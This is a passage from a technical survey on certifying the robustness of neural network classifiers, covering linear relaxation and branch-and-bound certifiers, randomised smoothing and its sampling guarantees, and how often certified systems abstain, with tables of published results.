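Methods that use straight-line bounds work less well for ℓ2 changes. The lines have to hold over a box of possible neuron values, while an ℓ2 perturbation set is a ball. With n neurons, the corners of a box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 32 times for 1,024 neurons. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the main reason ℓ2 bounds are loose, and introduces a method that cuts off the corners by also restricting the values to an ellipsoid.

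However, the ellipsoid's axes have to line up with the individual neurons. A layer's weights usually turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and if that ellipsoid is narrow, an upright one drawn around it includes a lot of empty space. Chiu and colleagues therefore keep both ellipsoids. Calculating fully with the tilted one would be too slow, so they replace the condition that is slowest to check with a stricter one that is easier to test. The result is still sound, but it can miss some proofs.

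### Complete search

Better lines cannot remove all the error in a linear relaxation. Suppose two ReLUs receive the same input z, which lies between −1 and 1, and the top label's lead is 0.3 plus the first output minus the second. The two outputs are always equal, so the lead is always 0.3. But the relaxation bounds each ReLU separately. Its best lower line for the first is 0.5z and its upper line for the second is 0.5z + 0.5, so it can only prove that the lead is at least 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is too low to certify the input.

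*Branch and bound* splits the problem at zero. When z is negative both ReLUs output 0, and when z is positive both output z. The lead is 0.3 in both cases, which together cover every possible input. The certifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. With 20 ReLUs that can cross zero, there may be more than a million cases, and each further ReLU can double the number. Good bounds settle many cases early, so the method is often much faster than checking every case.

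No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, because complete certification is NP-complete. It belongs to the class NP because one run of the network is enough to test a proposed counterexample, and it is among the hardest problems in that class because ReLU networks can imitate logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". By combining such pieces, we can build a network whose label changes only if its inputs satisfy a chosen logical formula. A fast complete certifier for every network would therefore also be a fast method for deciding whether any logical formula can be satisfied. *Lipschitz Thinking* concludes that complete verification is out of the question for real-time use on networks of interesting size, and considers relaxed verifiers still too slow as well.

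### Measured costs

In 2021 Leino and colleagues timed four certifiers on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. BCP computes a local Lipschitz bound for each image. KW, a later version of Wong and Kolter's certifier, uses linear relaxation. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

| Certifier | Whole test set | Average per image | Memory per image | VRA |
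|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 0.4 s | 0.04 ms | 1.8 MB | 58.4% |
| BCP | 5.8 s | 0.58 ms | 19.1 MB | 51.3% |
| KW | 2,515.6 s | 252 ms | 1,437.5 MB | 50.9% |
| Randomised smoothing | 36,845.5 s | 3,685 ms | 19.8 MB | 64.2% |

These figures are old averages over large batches, and KW ran on a different graphics card from the others. A car receives one image at a time and has to wait for a full pass through the network, so its delay would be longer than 0.04 milliseconds. Still, the fastest certifier also had the highest VRA of the three with deterministic guarantees, which suggests that training matters more than the precision of the check at inference time.

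Chiu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by running several certifiers on the same networks. The table gives VRA and average time per image for two small CIFAR-10 networks. Training kept the Lipschitz constant low in the first network but not in the second. The ℓ2 radius was 24/255 for the first and 32/255 for the second, and the branch-and-bound methods had a limit of 150 seconds per image.

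| Certifier | Network with a low constant | Network with a high constant |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 39% (0.20 s) | 0% (0.40 s) |
| α-CROWN | 7.5% (2.20 s) | 0.5% (2.51 s) |
| SDP-CROWN | 49% (4.75 s) | 9% (8.04 s) |
| Tilted ellipsoids | 51.5% (2.85 s) | 39.5% (24.57 s) |
| β-CROWN (branch and bound) | 20% (97.25 s) | 12.5% (122.15 s) |
| Tilted ellipsoids with branch and bound | 54% (8.70 s) | 49% (49.05 s) |
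| Upper limit, from attacks | 55.5% | 63.5% |

On the network with a high Lipschitz constant, the fast check, which uses the product of layer norms, certified no images. The best method certified 49% but took 49 seconds on average. On the other network, the fast check certified 39% of images out of a possible 55.5%, missing many that slower methods could certify. The fast check would take far less time than listed here if its bound were computed in advance.

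Longer searches did not make up for loose bounds. On both networks, β-CROWN took much longer than the tilted ellipsoids alone and certified far fewer images. On one larger network for handwritten digits, β-CROWN averaged the full 150 seconds per image and certified no images, while the product of layer norms certified 77% at one second per image.

### Running certifiers in sequence

A system can try a cheap certifier first and use a slower one only when that fails. Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022), in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, propose three stages:

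1. A fast, incomplete certifier looks for a proof. If it finds one, the system answers.
2. An attack algorithm looks for a nearby input with a different label. If it finds one, no proof can exist and the system abstains.
3. An exact certifier settles the remaining cases.

The second stage never releases an answer. Its purpose is to spare the third stage from searching for proofs that do not exist.

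Mangal and Păsăreanu tested the sequence on two networks. One is a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The other estimates how alert a driver is, for cars that sometimes hand back control, from data such as the car's speed and the driver's eye movements and heart rate. They trained both as GloRo Nets and used the Lipschitz check as the first stage. For the third stage they used Marabou, a solver that accepts only linear constraints and so cannot represent an ℓ2 ball exactly. They ran it on a box inside the ball, where any counterexample is also in the ball, and on a box around the ball, where any proof also covers the ball. Some inputs remained unresolved after both runs.

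| Network and radius | Proved by stage 1 | Counterexample in stage 2 | Settled by stage 3 | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.76% | 0.01% |
| Digits, 1.58 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.28% | 0.18% |
| Driver, 0.05 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 8.49% | 1.38% |
| Driver, 0.15 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 10.9% | 1.23% |

Fewer than 1% of inputs reached the exact certifier for the digits at the smaller radius, but about one in eight did for the driver network at the larger radius. The paper's conclusion that the system rarely needs the exact certifier fits the first result better than the second.

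The exact certifier also added almost no answers. Mangal and Păsăreanu included it to avoid needless use of the fallback, which it can do only by finding proofs that the first stage missed. On the digits it found only counterexamples. On the driver data it found proofs for 0.02% of inputs at the smaller radius, about two out of 11,819, and none at the larger. A system that abstained as soon as the Lipschitz check failed would have answered almost as often and much sooner.

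This is probably because both networks had been trained to suit the first stage. A second certifier could help more on the network with a low constant in Chiu and colleagues' tests. On that network, using the tilted ellipsoids after the layer-norm check would add 12.5 percentage points of correct, certified answers and take about three more seconds for each image that failed the check. For a system that can wait three seconds, such as one that sorts medical scans, a better incomplete certifier seems more useful as the next stage than an exact one.

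### Timeouts and worst-case delay

If a search runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, the system has to abstain, because answering would treat "no counterexample so far" as a proof. In the example with two ReLUs, a search that stopped after the negative values of z would have left the positive ones unchecked, and another network could have a counterexample there. A complete certifier with a time limit is therefore incomplete, but it remains sound if every timeout counts as a failure.

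With a time limit, the same image may pass on an idle computer and time out on a busy one. This affects VRA but does not break global robustness. The developer therefore has to measure VRA with the time limit and hardware of the deployed system. We could infer little from the 150-second figures above about a car with a 50-millisecond limit.

The average delay can also be misleading. Suppose the cheap check takes 1 millisecond, and 1% of images go on to a search that takes a minute. The average is about 0.6 seconds, but each image takes either 1 millisecond or about a minute. At 30 frames per second, a new search would start about every three seconds, and one machine could not keep up. An attacker who can choose the images might send more of the slow ones.

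Safety depends on the longest time that any one image can take. If the car has to act within 100 milliseconds, the network takes 20 and the fallback needs 30 to take effect, the certifier has to stop after 50. The Lipschitz check suits this requirement because it does nearly the same arithmetic for every image. Tobler and colleagues give a worst case of fewer than five comparisons per label, plus one subtraction and one multiplication, so the work grows with the number of labels and not with the difficulty of the image. Branch and bound has no useful time limit of its own, so the system has to impose one.

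### Reusing proofs between inputs

The Lipschitz bound is computed once and reused for every later input. Methods that analyse each input separately can reuse less, but a proof at a larger radius than necessary also covers some neighbouring inputs. If the required radius is ε and the system has certified x at a larger radius r, then by the triangle inequality every input within r − ε of x has the same answer and is certified at ε. With r = 0.3 and ε = 0.25, the system could reuse the proof for any image within 0.05 of x.

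Successive video frames will seldom be that close. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and brightening all of them by one step out of 255 moves the image by √3072/255 ≈ 0.22 in the ℓ2 norm.

Certifiers can also reuse work within a single proof. In the branch-and-bound method of Chiu and colleagues, each new case starts from the values the certifier optimized for its parent case, and the certifier computes the most computationally demanding term only once per image. Mini-batch verification handles several inputs together, which suits a test set, but a live system would have to hold the first image until others arrived.

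## What changes when the certificate comes from random sampling?

*Randomised smoothing* only has to run the network, whereas the Lipschitz check and bound propagation analyse its weights. The system runs the network on many noisy copies of the input, takes the majority answer and converts the size of the majority into a certified radius. This works for any network, but it takes hundreds or thousands of runs per input, and every certificate has a small chance of being false. The standard version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

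### From a vote to a radius

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any network. To make a noisy copy of an image x, the system adds a random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The *smoothed classifier* g gives x the label that f is most likely to give a noisy copy. Let p be the probability of that label. If p is more than 1/2, then g gives the same label to every input closer to x, in the ℓ2 norm, than

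R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The redness example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose x = 0.7, the threshold is 0.5 and σ = 0.2. A noisy copy falls below the threshold only if the noise is more than one standard deviation below zero, so 84.1% of copies get "stop". The formula gives R = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is the distance to the threshold. If an attacker moves x towards the threshold by d, the share of "stop" votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). That share stays above half as long as d is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

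A network's decision boundary on images can have any shape. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all base classifiers with the same p at x, the vote falls fastest for one whose boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change, as in the redness example. As the change grows, every other classifier therefore keeps its majority at least as long as this one. If p is all we know about f, we can't prove a larger radius, because f might have this flat boundary.

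For a given p, more noise gives a larger radius, but it also makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, the best σ for a radius of 0.5 was 0.25, which gave a VRA of 49% and an accuracy of 67% on unaltered images. For a radius of 3, the best σ was 1, and VRA fell to 12% and accuracy on unaltered images to 44%. Developers usually train f on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean ones gives unstable votes.

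### Predicting and certifying

No practical method computes p exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure that only predicts and another that certifies.

PREDICT draws n noisy copies of x and returns the most common label if its lead over the runner-up passes a statistical test. Otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a label other than g(x) is at most α, usually 0.001. At that α, if 100 copies split between two labels, the winner needs at least 67 of them. PREDICT establishes the label at x but gives no radius.

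CERTIFY first draws a small sample, usually 100 copies, to guess the top label. It then draws a larger one, usually 100,000 copies, and counts how often that label comes up. It uses the count to calculate a lower bound on p that is too high with probability at most α. If the bound is above 1/2, CERTIFY puts it into the formula and returns the label with a radius. Otherwise it abstains. With σ = 0.5 and 99,000 votes out of 100,000 for "stop", the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius about 1.15. A system that certifies each input at radius ε has to run CERTIFY and also abstain whenever the radius is below ε.

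PREDICT abstains when the sample does not establish which label is most common, while CERTIFY abstains when it does not establish that the most common label has a majority. Suppose the classifier labels 100,000 noisy copies of an image, 45% as "stop", 30% as "speed limit 50" and 25% as "yield". PREDICT returns "stop" because a lead of 15,000 votes is decisive, but CERTIFY abstains because "stop" has less than half the votes.

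CERTIFY loses some certificates here by treating all the votes against "stop" as if they went to one rival. The full theorem uses a separate upper bound on the runner-up's probability:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the lower bound for the leader and p_B the upper bound for the runner-up. With σ = 0.5, this would certify a radius of about 0.09 in the three-label example.

Predicting is much faster than certifying. On ImageNet, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies and abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. CERTIFY took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, which is consistent with its last place in Leino and colleagues' timings.

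### The sample budget limits the radius

Suppose every one of n noisy copies gets "stop". This does not prove that p = 1, because a slightly lower p could easily produce the same result. If p were below α^(1/n), however, the chance of n agreements in a row, pⁿ, would be less than α. The best possible lower bound is therefore α^(1/n), and the largest radius that n samples can certify is

σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

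With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 100 unanimous samples give a lower bound of 0.933 and a radius of 0.75. With 100,000 unanimous samples, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 1.9. Taking a thousand times as many samples increases the radius by a factor of about 2.5. The number of samples limits the certified radius even if f gives every input the same label and the true radius is infinite.

We can also calculate how many samples a required radius needs. At ε = 1 and σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p has to reach Φ(2), or 0.977, which takes at least 301 samples. With 300 the system would abstain on every image, and with 301 it would still abstain unless all the samples got the same label.

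### Errors add up over many queries

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, not the network f, whose answer may change well inside the certified radius. The system therefore has to release the majority label rather than the network's answer to the clean image. With g in place of F, the earlier theorem about altered inputs still holds, except with probability α for each query. The noise also has to be fresh, because an attacker who could predict it could search for an image on which those particular samples are misleading. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) state in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the attacker must not know the noise when choosing the alteration.

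At α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates in a million queries is at most 1,000. The actual number is usually lower, because a certificate can be false only if g is not locally robust at the input and the sample is unusually favourable.

The share of issued certificates that are false can exceed α, because α bounds the chance of a false certificate on each input. Suppose α is 0.001, g is locally robust at only 100,000 of the million inputs, and the system certifies all of those. The other 900,000 could produce up to 900 false certificates, or about 0.9% of those issued, which is nine times α. An attacker can also submit the same fragile image repeatedly, since each attempt draws fresh noise. Ten thousand attempts could yield about ten false certificates.

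The standard correction uses the *union bound*, by which the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the chance of any false certificate in a million queries to at most 0.001, the system runs each query at α = 10⁻⁹. The table gives the largest radius the system can certify with each budget at σ = 0.5 when every sample agrees.

| Samples per input | α = 0.001 | α = 10⁻⁹ |
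|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 | 2.05 |

Correcting α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁹ reduces the radius by about 7% with 100,000 samples and by over 40% with 100 samples. Tripling the number of samples would preserve the original radius, because 10⁻⁹ is the cube of 0.001 and the bound α^(1/n) stays the same.

If the operator does not know how many queries will come, they can allow the kth query an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)), since these probabilities never add up to more than α. The millionth query then has an error probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, which takes five times the original number of samples. For a system with enough computing power for sampling, the extra computation needed for lifetime protection is fairly modest. This protection does not cover rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic,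 which can also produce false certificates.

### Choosing the noise separately for each input

Using the same σ for every image is a compromise. An image far from any boundary could keep its label under heavy noise and get a larger radius, while an image near a boundary might lose its label under the same noise. Choosing σ for each image might avoid this trade-off, but it breaks the proof, because a certificate at x covers only the classifier smoothed with the σ chosen for x. If a neighbouring input gets a different σ, the system uses a different smoothed classifier for it, and the certificate no longer applies.

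Suppose f answers "stop" when redness is between 0.5 and 0.7, and "other" elsewhere. At 0.60 the system picks σ = 0.05, and about 95% of noisy copies get "stop", which gives a radius of 0.08. At 0.62 it picks σ = 0.5, and 84% of copies get "other", which gives a radius of 0.50. Each certificate is correct for its own σ, but the system has certified conflicting answers for inputs only 0.02 apart. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) makes the same objection to earlier methods, arguing that the certified input and the altered one must share the same noise distribution.

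Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, chose the σ that gave each image the largest certified radius. Choosing σ separately for each image breaks the proof behind the certificate, so they restored it by storing every input the system has answered, with its label and certified region. If a new input falls inside a stored region with a different label, the system returns the stored label. If the labels differ but only the regions overlap, the system shrinks the new region. Neither conflict occurred in their experiments.

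Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the memory prevents the system from handling inputs in parallel and makes its answers depend on earlier inputs. The memory also makes the certificate less meaningful. If an altered image arrives first, the system stores its label for the whole region and would then give the original the same label, so the two answers would agree but the attacker's image would have determined both.

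Another repair is to limit how much σ can vary between neighbours. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) showed that the limit must be very strict for images. On CIFAR-10 with p = 0.999, no certificate based on p alone can cover a neighbour whose σ is less than 95.3% of the σ at x. On ImageNet the figure is 99.4%.

For a given σ, noise vectors with thousands of coordinates all have nearly the same length. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the length is about 27.7, give or take 0.35. Reducing σ to 95.3% of that value shortens it to about 26.4. A worst-case network could label the same image "stop" under nearly all the longer noise vectors and "other" under most of the shorter ones. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) reports that Súkeník and colleagues themselves found little benefit from varying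 σ within such limits.

Sun and colleagues instead let σ vary across the input space but require it to be constant within each certified region. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and certifies that choice within some radius. A second, smoothed with the chosen σ, picks the label and certifies it. The final radius is the smaller of the two radii. Each certification can run at error level α/2, so that by the union bound the total error is at most α. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 samples, this took 22.58 seconds per image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

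The extra time is worthwhile only for a system that needs good results at many radii. On ImageNet, the two-stage method reached a VRA of 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1, while a fixed σ of 0.5 reached 64.4% and 52.4%. At radius 2, the two-stage method reached 17.0% and a fixed σ of 1 reached 24.0%. A deployed system usually checks one radius, so its developer would do better to tune one σ for that radius.

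### Stopping early

A fixed budget of 100,000 samples is often wasteful. If the first ten noisy copies of an image get ten different labels, the other 99,990 will almost certainly not get it certified. A budget can also be too small, but a system whose certified radius falls just short of ε cannot simply draw more samples and test again. The first test has already used all of α, and each further test adds another chance of a false certificate.

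In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), Horváth and colleagues divide α in advance among the sampling stages. Their system tries to certify with a small sample and moves to a larger one only if that fails. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Voráček tested a version with stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples, each of which gets a quarter of α.

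Voráček replaces the stages with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain p with probability at least 1 − α. The system can check the interval any number of times and stop as soon as it lies entirely above or below the required value. One way to build the sequence is to update the interval only when the number of samples reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, giving each update a smaller share of α than the last.

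The other way uses a betting game. Suppose the system has to rule out p = 0.977. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on whether each copy will get the top label, at odds that would be fair if p were 0.977. In a fair game, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the system can reject 0.977 at α = 0.001 as soon as the stake reaches 1,000, however many copies that takes. Betting the whole stake on the top label each time would reach 1,000 after 301 copies in a row got that label, but a single copy with a different label would reduce the stake to zero. Voráček's method splits each bet according to the labels so far, so some copies can get other labels without wiping out the stake. The system plays this game for all values of p at once, and the values it has not rejected form the interval.

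The table shows the average number of samples needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is certifiable at each radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Four stages | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Confidence sequence, doubling | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Confidence sequence, betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

Betting used 46 to 188 times fewer samples than the fixed budget, and it cut the average time from 0.13–0.30 seconds with the four stages to 0.05–0.17 seconds. It does this without weakening the guarantee, so it is the most useful improvement for a live system. But the averages include images that the test quickly rejects, and an image whose p is very close to the required value can take far longer. The system therefore still needs a cap on samples, which works like a time limit.

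Voráček also describes certifying an auxiliary network that is faster to certify, then transferring the result to the original. If the two networks disagree on at most 1% of noisy copies of an input, a label with probability 0.98 under one has probability at least 0.97 under the other. This can help when a developer has compressed or otherwise modified a network, but each new input still needs a certificate from one of the two.

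### Replacing most of the samples

Two methods from 2026 go further and run the network far fewer times, but they change what the certificate proves.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once. They approximate its behaviour around the image with a linear function and use it to calculate how noise would spread the scores. They convert this spread into a distribution over label probabilities and sample from it, which takes little computation. Certification was nearly ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

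The confidence bound from Lin and colleagues covers only the error from sampling their approximation, and drawing more samples does not show how far the approximation is from the network. Although they present the result as a formal guarantee, they derive the approximation for small noise. A typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14, and a network can be far from linear over that distance, so this certificate is weaker than the one from ordinary smoothing.

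Zargarbashi and colleagues openly give up the guarantee for each input. Their system approves an answer if the network's score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by running the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images, so that the single-copy test rarely approves an image that the full certificate rejects. On average across future inputs, even altered ones, at most 5% will be approved answers that the alteration has changed.

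On ImageNet at radius 0.14, this test took 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of them for the majority label, while the full certificate took 2,000. The 51-run test approved 56.1% of images and the full certificate approved 70.1%. Running the full certificate on every image that the 51-run test rejected raised the approval rate to 72.4%, at an average of 829 runs per image. The extra 2.3% are images that the 51-run test approved and the full certificate would have rejected.

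The method works less well at larger radii, because the threshold has to allow for the attacker's influence on the score. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% under attack at radius 0.14, the error rate on the calibration images has to be below about 2.7%. At radius 0.75 it has to be below about 0.08%, and 500 images are too few to establish that. The low-compute test certified nothing at that radius.

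Over a million queries, a 5% limit allows up to 50,000 changed answers, compared with 1,000 false certificates at α = 0.001. The rate can be higher for particular classes, and the limit no longer holds if the original images stop resembling the calibration set. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate these errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

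The largest LipNeXt network is listed at 41.2% VRA on ImageNet at the same radius, with one run per image and no sampling error. Full smoothing reached 56.1% with 2,000 runs per image. The networks differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how much VRA sampling gains in exchange for the extra runs and the sampling error.

### Reporting the abstentions

With sampling, the abstention rate depends on the number of samples as well as the model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Robust Privacy*, which uses certificates to protect privacy. If every record within distance R of a patient's record gets the same answer, someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which of those records produced it. The researchers smoothed a classifier that flags high-risk patients from insurance data, using σ = 1 and α = 0.01. Raising the number of samples from 1,000 to 5,000 cut abstentions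 from 8.12% to 3.63%, and accuracy rose from 81.95% to 84.21%.

Jin and colleagues count every abstention in this experiment because a query that fails certification has no valid radius to report. They write that "suppressing abstention would overstate the certified guarantee." If a system returned the majority label for the 8.12% of queries that failed certification, users would assume those answers had the same protection as the rest. Leaving these queries out of the statistics would also mislead, since the typical radius would then describe only the easier inputs.

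In a second experiment, on attacks that reconstruct faces from a model's answers, they made the system return a label every time. They wanted to measure whether smoothing itself hindered the attack, and refusals would have made the defence look better than it was. They claimed no certified radius for those answers. A deployed system that certifies its inputs has to let users see when it abstains, but it should keep the radii private. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that attackers can use the radii to find smaller successful changes.

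## How often does such a system abstain?

Papers on certified classifiers usually report two numbers, the accuracy of the bare model and its VRA. These give only a range for the abstention rate. To calculate it exactly, we also need the share of test inputs that pass certification.

The inputs in a labelled test set fall into four groups, depending on whether the model is right and whether the certifier passes the input. Each letter stands for the share of inputs in one group.

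| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | a | c |
| Model is wrong | b | d |

The system answers the inputs in a and b and abstains on those in c and d. Therefore:

- abstention rate = c + d
- VRA = a
- accuracy of the bare model = a + c
- accuracy of the certified answers = a/(a + b)

Accuracy minus VRA gives c, the correct answers the system withholds. The two published numbers do not determine how the model's errors divide between b and d. The system abstains only on c if it certifies every error, and on everything except a if it certifies none. The abstention rate therefore lies between accuracy minus VRA and 1 minus VRA, a range as wide as the model's error rate.

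The CIFAR-10 network that Leino and colleagues trained in 2021 has an accuracy of 77.0% and a verified-robust accuracy (VRA) of 58.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. It withholds correct answers on 18.6% of images and may withhold wrong ones on up to 23.0% more, so it abstains on between 18.6% and 41.6% of images. Between 71.7% and 100% of its certified answers are correct.

### Cases with complete figures

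Tobler and colleagues report that their network for Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, is 89.1% accurate. At a radius of 0.25, the certifier passes 83.65% of the pictures, so the system abstains on 16.35%. VRA, the share of pictures that are both certified and classified correctly, is 79.54%, which means 95.1% of the certified answers are right.

Out of 1,000 pictures, the system would answer about 795 correctly and 41 incorrectly, and send 164 to the fallback. The model had the right label for about 96 of those 164 (58.5%), compared with 95.1% of the pictures that passed the check. The check therefore also filters out errors here, although it tests only whether the answer stays the same.

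*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives the same figures for Tobler and colleagues' three networks and for three new ones. The table applies the four-group accounting to all six networks. HIGGS is a physics dataset with two classes, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters in either 62 or 47 classes. All values are percentages except the radius, which for HIGGS is in rescaled units.

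| Data | Radius | Certified, right | Certified, wrong | Withheld, right | Withheld, wrong | Abstention rate | Accuracy of certified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 0.34 | 3.00 | 1.26 | 4.26 | 99.6 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 4.11 | 9.56 | 6.79 | 16.35 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 10.17 | 21.79 | 32.09 | 53.88 | 77.9 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 20.19 | 9.22 | 7.90 | 17.12 | 75.6 |
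| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 10.80 | 7.70 | 6.13 | 13.83 | 87.5 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 6.50 | 12.34 | 9.91 | 22.25 | 91.6 |

The HIGGS system abstains about as often as the Fashion MNIST system, but almost a quarter of the HIGGS system's certified answers are wrong. A low abstention rate alone is therefore a poor target. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" never has to abstain, but it is right on only a tenth of them.

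These rates come from unaltered test inputs, and an attacker may be able to raise them. They were also calculated as if the network made no rounding errors. When Murray's certifier allows for rounding, abstentions rise from 16.35% to 17.84% on Fashion MNIST and from 53.88% to 81.10% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's rounding errors before release reduces the CIFAR-10 figure to 67.05%.

### Why the check fails

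A check fails if a nearby input gets a different label, if the certifier's bounds are too loose to prove that none does, or if time runs out. A developer can fix the first problem only by changing the network, while a better certifier or a longer time limit may fix the others.

An attack can identify many cases of the first kind. If it finds an input within ε that gets a different label, no sound certifier could have passed the original. In Murray's tests on a CIFAR-10 network, attacks changed the answer for 33.4% of the test images. The certifier passed 46.1%, and the remaining 20.5% were undecided. The network itself therefore caused at least 62% of the abstentions. Tobler and colleagues attacked their MNIST network in the same way. Their system abstained on 4.26% of all digits, made up of 2.54% for which the attacks changed the answer and 1.72% that were undecided.

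An input may be undecided because the certifier was too imprecise to pass it or because the attack missed a counterexample. Running an exact certifier to completion shows which. In Mangal and Păsăreanu's sequence of checks for the driver-alertness network, the exact certifier proved robustness for almost none of the inputs that the Lipschitz check had failed to certify, so nearly all of those abstentions occurred because the network was not robust on those inputs.

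Running a second certifier on the same network can also reveal loose bounds. Murray used DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method, to certify only a box inside the ℓ2 ball. Its VRA on Fashion MNIST was 49.4%, compared with 79.5% for the Lipschitz check. Any picture that passes the Lipschitz check is also robust within the smaller box, so DeepPoly failed on at least 30% of the pictures even though the Lipschitz check had proved them robust. DeepPoly did better on CIFAR-10, with 41.3% against 36.0%, but some of that advantage may come from the smaller region.

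The Lipschitz check would be exact only if the score fell at its maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes *signed distance classifiers*, two-class networks designed so that the score equals the distance to the boundary. With a perfect one, the system would abstain only on inputs within ε of the boundary.

A certifier that searches for a proof can abstain because it runs out of time, and a developer can count these cases by logging timeouts separately. In Chiu and colleagues' tests on the larger digit network, for example, β-CROWN timed out on every image, although the layer-norm check showed that most of them could be certified.

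### Radius, classes and difficulty

For a given network, the abstention rate cannot fall as the radius grows, because a proof at a larger radius also covers every smaller one. Training a separate network for each radius does not remove the effect. Leino and colleagues' MNIST network for a radius of 0.3 has 99.0% accuracy and 95.7% VRA, so it abstains on 3.3% to 4.3% of digits. Their network for a radius of 1.58 has 97.0% accuracy and 62.8% VRA, so it abstains on 34.2% to 37.2%.

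A system may abstain more often when there are more classes, because the top label has to beat more alternatives by a sufficient margin. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) report that, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, GloRo Nets abstained on 20.4% of images from EuroSAT (satellite photographs in ten land-use classes), 64.0% from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 63.9% from Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

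The number of classes matters less than how hard they are to separate. In Murray's results, the EMNIST system with 62 classes abstains less often than the one with 47 at the same radius. The classes in the 62-class version have unequal sizes, which may make the average input easier. CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT both have ten classes, but at the same radius Tobler and colleagues' network abstains on 53.9% of CIFAR-10 images, while the EuroSAT network abstains on 20.4% of its images.

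Much of the CIFAR-10 abstention rate is due to the network's design. Tobler and colleagues' certifier handles only fully connected layers, which work poorly on photographs. The best current network abstains on at most 18.3% of CIFAR-10 images at the same radius.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

That network is one of the LipNeXt models that Hu and colleagues published in January 2026. With extra training data, LipNeXt had a higher VRA on CIFAR-10 at each of three ℓ2 radii than every earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. The ImageNet models also exceeded earlier results, without extra data. Hu and colleagues report accuracy and VRA but not the share of inputs certified, so the table lists the range of possible abstention rates.

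| Data | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy | VRA | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 11.0–18.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 24.1–31.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 36.9–44.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 15.8–58.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 18.6–77.6% |

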